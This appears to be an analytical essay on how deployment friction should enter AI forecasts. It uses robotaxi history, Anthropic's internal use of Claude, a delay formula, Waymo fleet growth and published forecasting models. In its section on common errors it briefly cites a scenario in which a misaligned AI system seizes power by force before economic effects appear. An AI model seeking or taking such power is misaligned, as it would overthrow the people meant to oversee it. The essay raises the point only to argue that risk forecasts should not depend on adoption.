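If laboratories face almost no friction, their own use of AI should show what the models can do. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Patel in February 2026 that coding models made the work perhaps 15 to 20 per cent faster, up from about 5 per cent six months earlier. By August Claude was writing a large majority of the code that went into Anthropic's production systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Anthropic said then that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the speed had doubled. These are all the company's own estimates.

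Anthropic had wanted to use Claude for research all along, so most of the speed-up probably came from better models. An internal experiment supports this explanation. The Next Web reported that, at difficult moments in real research sessions, Claude chose a better next step than the human researcher 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026.

But a model can write most of the code without doubling the pace of research. If coding takes 40 per cent of a project's time, doing it instantly makes the project only about 1.7 times as fast. Anthropic needs no permit to hand the rest of the work to Claude, and has strong commercial reasons to do so. The work people still do there is therefore probably mostly work that Claude can't yet do or that Anthropic doesn't yet trust it with. Arizona was similar for robotaxis, because its rules were easy and the limits of the technology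 became visible there.

### Prescriptions

Medicine is closer to the robotaxi pattern. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the US Food and Drug Administration supervises medical devices and the European Union's AI Act sets strict requirements for high-risk uses. A regulator could, for example, let an AI prescribe acne creams, with a doctor checking every prescription for the first 500 patients and only a sample after that. Robotaxis went through similar stages, first with a safety driver on board and later with remote help.

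The first stage could be short, however. At 50 patients a day, the AI would reach 500 patients in ten days. By the rule used for robotaxis, 500 patients without a serious mistake give 95 per cent confidence only that the rate of serious mistakes is below about one in 167. The regulator might accept such weak evidence for an acne cream, because a bad one rarely does lasting harm. For a heart drug it would presumably want thousands of patients, so the delay would be longer.

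### Is it friction or ability?

Patel (2025) argues in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that "diffusion" is an excuse for models that can't yet do the job. Companies hire people all the time, even though hiring is slow and a bad choice is expensive. A model as able as a person would be easier to take on, because it could read the company's files in minutes and the company could copy one that had already done the job well. Patel notes that AI companies earned about a ten-thousandth of what knowledge workers earn in wages, and concludes that the models were nowhere near as capable as those workers.

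The reasoning resembles the argument about Alphabet's money, that if the usual obstacles are small and the service still hasn't arrived, the machine probably isn't good enough. But revenue is a poor measure of ability. If a model does work worth $100 and competition drives its price down to $1, only the $1 appears in the company's accounts.

In his interview with Patel, Amodei gave a comparison that isolates friction better. Any developer can start using Claude Code, his company's programming agent, in minutes, but start-ups adopt it many months earlier than large companies, where lawyers, security staff and several layers of managers have to agree first. Both groups are offered the same product, so most of the difference must come from the customers. Amodei sells the product and gave no exact figures, but he has little reason to exaggerate how long his customers take. The delay is real friction,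 but it is far shorter than the decades in the historical examples.

The limits of the models' ability explain at least part of what is left. Patel told Amodei that he had tried for years to build tools from language models for his own work, but still hired people to do that work. When he wanted the best clips from a transcript, a model did perhaps a seven-out-of-ten job, and he couldn't help it improve over time as he would an employee. Patel follows AI closely and needs no permit to use it, so ignorance and regulation can't explain his choice. This is one person's impression from early 2026, though, and newer models may do better.

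Seven-out-of-ten work can still be very useful to someone who checks it, but it is not good enough to go unsupervised. Similarly, a car that drove well for an hour in 2014 still needed a safety driver.

### Which uses resemble robotaxis

The table compares uses of AI on four features that slowed robotaxis. The ratings are rough judgements, and a single profession can appear in several rows.

| Use | Physical danger | Licence or approval | Can someone undo a mistake? | New equipment | Like robotaxis? |
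|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting text and answering questions | Low | None | Usually, if a person checks | None | No |
| AI research inside a laboratory | Low for most experiments; disputed for very capable models | None in most cases | Usually, for a failed experiment | More chips | No |
| Ordinary programming | Low | None | Usually, but not after a data leak | None | Hardly |
| Customer service | Low | Rarely | Usually, with a refund or a second call | None | Hardly |
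| Court filings | Low | A lawyer must take responsibility | Sometimes | None | Partly |
| Software for hospitals or power grids | High | Often | Often not | Some | Largely |
| Acne prescriptions | Low | Yes | Usually | None | Partly |
| Treatment of serious illness | High | Yes | Often not | Sometimes | Largely |
| Robots in homes and factories | Moderate to high | Safety rules | Not after an injury | A robot for each job | Yes |

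These features slow AI at different stages. Danger and permanent mistakes raise the reliability a service needs before it can start, so developers must reach more nines in Karpathy's "march of nines" before launch. Licensing slows the spread to other places more than it slows the first service, which needs only one willing regulator. The need for new equipment slows growth after everything else works. Waymo is at that stage on ordinary streets, and any company that sells robots will reach it too.

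The first four rows have very little of this friction, and a forecaster who expected delays like those of robotaxis would have missed both ChatGPT's billion users and the change inside Anthropic. But a low rating in every column doesn't mean a use of AI is imminent. Patel needed nobody's permission to give his transcripts to a model, but he still hired people. A forecast for those rows depends mainly on how soon the models will be reliable enough, and the most hopeful forecasters of self-driving cars got the same question wrong about cars.

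## How to put deployment friction into an AI forecast

An AI that treats heart disease and one that runs a laboratory's experiments face such different delays that a forecaster who allows the same number of years for both will get at least one of them badly wrong. A short formula keeps the sources of delay apart:

*D* = *C* + max(*P*, *O*) + *T* × log₂(*s*₁/*s*₀)

*D* is the date when the AI's share of some kind of work reaches *s*₁, the share the forecast is about, and *C* is the date when the AI can do that work reliably. *P* is the wait for permission after *C*, *O* is the time the company needs to prepare staff, equipment and contracts, and max(*P*, *O*) is the longer of the two. *s*₀ is the AI's share of the work when the service opens, and *T* is the time the AI's share takes to double.

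Using the formula takes some preparation:

1. Name the milestone and the use. "AI will transform medicine" is too vague to date, but "AI will handle a quarter of repeat prescriptions in one country" is not.
2. Forecast when the AI will do that job reliably, at a price somebody would pay.
3. Estimate how long permission and preparation will take from then on.
4. Decide which of these delays run side by side.
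5. Add the time the service needs to grow to the target share.
6. Give each input a range.
7. Write down in advance what would change the estimate.

The capability date is usually the hardest input to define. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines artificial general intelligence in a way that a forecaster could adapt to a single job. The AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost at most five times as much as the human. This definition covers reliability and price but not adoption, which is a separate question.

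Capability forecasts can be too late as well as too early. In the same survey, the median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete software tasks of up to 3.4 hours with 80 per cent success, on METR's measure. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a new Anthropic model.

Whether to add the delays together or use only the longest depends on what the company can do while it waits. If a regulator needs 18 months and the company can spend six of them hiring and training staff, the preparation adds no delay. If the company won't hire anyone until it has the permit, the total is 24 months. Only the part of the wait that falls after the capability date delays deployment. Arizona gave permission before Waymo was ready to serve the public, so the permission process there added little or no delay.

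### A doubling time from Waymo's fleet

Waymo's fleet offers a real doubling time for a service that needs a new machine for every few customers. Waymo's *Scaling our fleet through US manufacturing* (2025) put the fleet at over 1,500 vehicles in May 2025, and it had passed 4,000 by the start of September 2026, 16 months later. The doubling time is:

*T* = 16 / log₂(4,000/1,500) = 16 / 1.415 ≈ 11.3 months

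Waymo's fleet would have to double another 4.6 times to grow from 4,000 to 100,000 vehicles. At the same pace, that would take about 52 months, until early 2031.

There is reason to doubt that the pace will hold. By May 2025, Waymo had received its last delivery from Jaguar and planned to turn those cars into more than 2,000 additional robotaxis by the end of 2026, so most of the growth since then probably came from cars it already owned. The next doublings depend on new models, and AutoTechInsight's *Waymo opens Ojai robo-taxi to all riders in three US markets* (2026) counted only about 300 of the next-generation Ojai in commercial service.

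Each doubling also requires twice as many new vehicles as the last. To get from 50,000 vehicles to 100,000 in 11.3 months, Waymo would have to add about 4,400 a month, compared with roughly 160 a month between May 2025 and September 2026. At $100,000 each, the 50,000 additional vehicles would cost $5 billion.

Recent ride numbers give less reason for optimism than vehicle numbers. Waymo's co-chief executive expected a million rides a week by the end of 2026, according to Technology Magazine's *Waymo Targets One Million Weekly Autonomous Trips by 2026*. Waymo was providing 500,000 a week at the start of September, so it had four months to double that number. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, expected the fourth-quarter report to show about 650,000 a week, and cited safety actions and regulation as reasons for caution.

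The largest uncertainty is whether growth will keep compounding. One member of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel argued that growth would be closer to linear because Waymo has to adapt its system to each region, down to individual junctions. If Waymo kept adding 2,500 vehicles every 16 months, it would need about 51 years to reach 100,000. Forecasters who agree about the present fleet can therefore differ by nearly half a century on when it will reach that size, depending on which kind of growth they assume. Waymo's recent growth favours compounding, but 16 months of data is a weak basis for a four-year projection.

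Growth could also speed up. Another panelist thought Tesla might deploy five times as many cars as Waymo because Tesla already has the factories. If it did, the two fleets together would reach 100,000 cars over two years sooner than Waymo alone.

### Two invented cases

Suppose two AI systems become reliable enough for their jobs in July 2027, and each starts with 0.5 per cent of the work. The target is 25 per cent, which is a 50-fold increase, or 5.64 doublings.

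One example is a licensed medical service. The regulator needs 18 months to approve it, the company needs six months to prepare, and use then doubles every six months. Use begins in January 2029 and takes 34 months to reach 25 per cent of the work, in October 2031.

The other is a research assistant that a laboratory builds for its own staff. It needs no outside approval, connecting it to the laboratory's systems takes four weeks, and use doubles every six weeks. Growth to a quarter of the work takes 34 weeks, so the assistant reaches that share by March 2028. Such fast growth is possible, since Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of its research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February, which implies a doubling time of less than six weeks.

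The table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Licensed service | Laboratory use |
|---|---|---|
| None | October 2031 | March 2028 |
| Capability arrives a year later | October 2032 | March 2029 |
| The longer delay doubles | April 2033 | April 2028 |
| The doubling time doubles | August 2034 | November 2028 |
| Starting share is 0.1 per cent | December 2032 | June 2028 |
| Target share is 50 per cent | April 2032 | May 2028 |

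For the licensed service, the doubling time matters most, so estimating it carefully is more useful than spending weeks studying the regulator. Immediate approval would bring the date forward by only 12 months, because the company would still need six months to prepare. In the laboratory, a one-year error about capability matters more than any other change in the table, and friction hardly matters.

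The starting share is easy to overlook. A service that opens with one clinic may have far less than 0.5 per cent of the work, and starting from 0.1 per cent delays the licensed service by another 14 months.

The formula also assumes that use keeps doubling at the same pace, which cannot continue as the share approaches 100 per cent. A common correction replaces each share *s* with *s*/(1 − *s*), so that growth slows as fewer customers remain. This adds about two months to the licensed service's forecast for a target of 25 per cent and 20 months for a target of 90 per cent, so a forecast about near-universal use should include the correction.

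### Ranges and revisions

"October 2031" looks far more precise than it is. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that capability will arrive before February 2027 and a 10% chance that it will arrive after July 2029. The forecaster also expects permission to take 9 to 36 months and use to double every 4 to 12 months, with about a 10% chance of falling below each range and about a 10% chance of falling above it.

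Adding up all the early values gives September 2029, and adding up all the late ones gives February 2038. That range is too wide, because everything is unlikely to go well, or badly, at once. If the inputs are independent, a rough shortcut is to square the errors, add them and take the square root. On the late side, the three inputs could add 24, 18 and 34 months, which gives:

√(24² + 18² + 34²) ≈ 45 months

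The same calculation for the early side gives about 15 months, so the range runs from mid-2030 to mid-2035. It extends further on the late side, so the middle of the forecast should be somewhat later than October 2031. If the errors are likely to occur together, the range should be wider. For example, a patient's death could both slow the regulator and put off customers.

The forecaster should also write down in 2026 which events would move the date, so that a slow first year is harder to explain away later. For the licensed service, these might be a published error rate, the regulator's acceptance of the application, and the share of the work after a year. If that share rises only from 0.5 to 1 per cent in the first year, use is doubling every 12 months instead of every six, and the forecast should move to August 2034.

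### How published forecasts treat delay

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) estimated how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to being able to automate all of them. He guessed that this would require about 10,000 times as much "effective compute", which combines computing power with the quality of the algorithms. He then simulated how fast investment and AI's own contribution to research would provide this increase, and the median result was 2.9 years.

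Davidson's definition already includes some delay. He counts a task only if AI could "readily" do it, meaning that companies could profitably rearrange their work within a year if they made this a priority. Otherwise the model ignores the lag between developing an AI and deploying it. Davidson adjusted the results by eye for this lag and for possible sudden jumps in capability that the model could not represent. The adjustment left the median at about three years but moved the 90th percentile from 12.5 years to 20 and the 10th from 0.8 to 0.3. Because lags and jumps have opposite effects on the forecast, readers cannot tell how much time he allowed for either.

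Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* separates how fast AI's capabilities improve from how fast its effects on the world grow. He thinks the effects probably matter more but are harder to forecast. His figures for economic growth leave out various possible delays, so they are closer to estimates of what AI could do than of when it would affect the economy.

*GATE* (2025), a model by the research group Epoch AI, instead applies friction to investment. Adding chips and other capital quickly becomes increasingly expensive, so building twice as fast costs more than twice as much. This resembles the way factories and depots limit Waymo's growth. But in the model a single benevolent planner decides how much to invest and which tasks to automate, and *GATE* describes the result as a benchmark with "minimal market frictions". By default, workers move instantly to the tasks that AI can't do, while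 in the alternative setting they never move. *GATE* leaves rules that stop AI from replacing judges or lawyers to a future version. In the terms of the delay formula, it models capability and part of growth in detail but has no wait for permission.

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* in effect sets both delays close to zero for AI research inside laboratories. That is reasonable there, but a forecaster could not apply the same assumption to hospitals.

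The Forecasting Research Institute instead asks its panel directly about adoption, so each panelist has to decide how much delay to include. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report the panel's forecasts of the share of American ride-hailing trips that driverless cars would provide, and estimate that the share was 0.27 per cent in late 2024.

| Group | Median for 2027 | Median for 2030 |
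|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7 per cent | 20 per cent |
| Superforecasters | 2 per cent | 8 per cent |
| Public | 5 per cent | 12 per cent |

Panelists with high forecasts stressed Waymo's safety record and rapid growth. Those with low forecasts mentioned differing state rules, the price of the cars, snow, and opposition from drivers. Both groups thus considered capability and friction together, and disagreed mainly about how quickly a working service could spread.

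Dan Mayland, a superforecaster and co-author of the study, explained his answer in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. He started from 0.27 per cent and doubled it every year, which gave 2.2 per cent in 2027 and 17.3 per cent in 2030. He thought he was below the experts for 2027 because he gave more weight to regulatory and physical barriers. He also warned that a single year without growth would halve his 2030 figure to 8.6 per cent, which is close to the superforecasters' median.

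Waymo's share of ride-hailing in September 2026 gives an early check on these forecasts. One panelist's calculation implies about 14 million ride-hailing trips a day in the United States, so Waymo's 500,000 a week would be 0.5 per cent. Goldman Sachs' *Autonomous vehicle market forecast to grow ridesharing presence* equates 35,000 robotaxis with roughly 8 per cent of the market, which would give Waymo's 4,000 robotaxis about 0.9 per cent. To reach the experts' 7 per cent by the end of 2027, the share would have to double every four to five and a half months. If it doubles every 11.3 months, it will be between 1.4 and 2.4 per cent by then, so the superforecasters' 2 per cent looks much better.

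The 2030 forecasts are harder to separate. At the same pace, the share would be between 12 and 22 per cent by the end of that year, a range that includes the experts' median but is above the superforecasters'. Goldman Sachs's forecast of 35,000 vehicles would require the fleet to double only about every 17 months from September 2026. All of these forecasters accept that the cars work, and their forecasts differ almost entirely because they expect different growth rates.

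Murphy and colleagues' panel also forecast the share of American working hours that generative AI would assist. The survey gave a starting figure of 2 per cent for late 2024, and the median expert expected 18 per cent by 2030. At that rate, the share doubles about every 23 months, which is twice Waymo's doubling time. This is surprisingly slow for software that needs no new vehicles, though the panelists may have thought that the easiest uses had already spread.

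### Common errors

Forecasters can easily count one delay twice when their inputs come from different sources. Davidson's dates already allow companies up to a year to rearrange their work, so a forecaster who adds another year for the same changes will be a year too late. Waymo's doubling time already includes the wait for permits and depots in its new cities, so a forecaster who uses it as the growth rate should add time for permission only before the first service starts.

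Friction is also a poor guide to dangers that need no market. If a model can find and exploit weaknesses in a power grid's software, a single user with access can do harm. The forecast then needs no growth term, and a criminal will not wait for a licence. The danger begins at the capability date plus the time such a person needs to get the model, which could be zero if that person already works at the laboratory. Davidson warns that economic signs may appear only long after dangerous capabilities exist. In his most extreme example, regulation prevents almost all economic effects of AI until a misaligned system seizes power by force. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* sensibly asks about such harms, and about when a major government will restrict a model's release, without tying either question to adoption.

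Better AI may shorten delays that forecasters often treat as fixed. A capable model could prepare an application to a regulator, test the service on thousands of simulated patients or help a hospital reorganise its work. If each doubling of the licensed service took 10 per cent less time than the one before, growth would take 27 months instead of 34. Some waits would barely change, such as a public consultation whose length is set by law or a trial that has to follow patients for a year. It therefore makes sense to divide a delay into work that AI could speed up and waiting time that it couldn't. Delays can also get longer, as EHang found when another company's crash made Chinese regulators more cautious.

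A forecast that includes friction still needs a date for when the AI will be capable. The most tempting mistake is to leave that date out and predict only that the technology will take decades to spread, which the history of robotaxis seems to support. Suppose two people both predict that an AI will do a quarter of some kind of work by 2032. One expects it to be capable in 2027 and to spread over five years, while the other expects it to be capable in 2031 and to spread in one. They disagree about what the AI will be able to do for most of the years before 2032. If both had written down a capability date, a good test of the AI could show by the end of 2028 that one of them was wrong.
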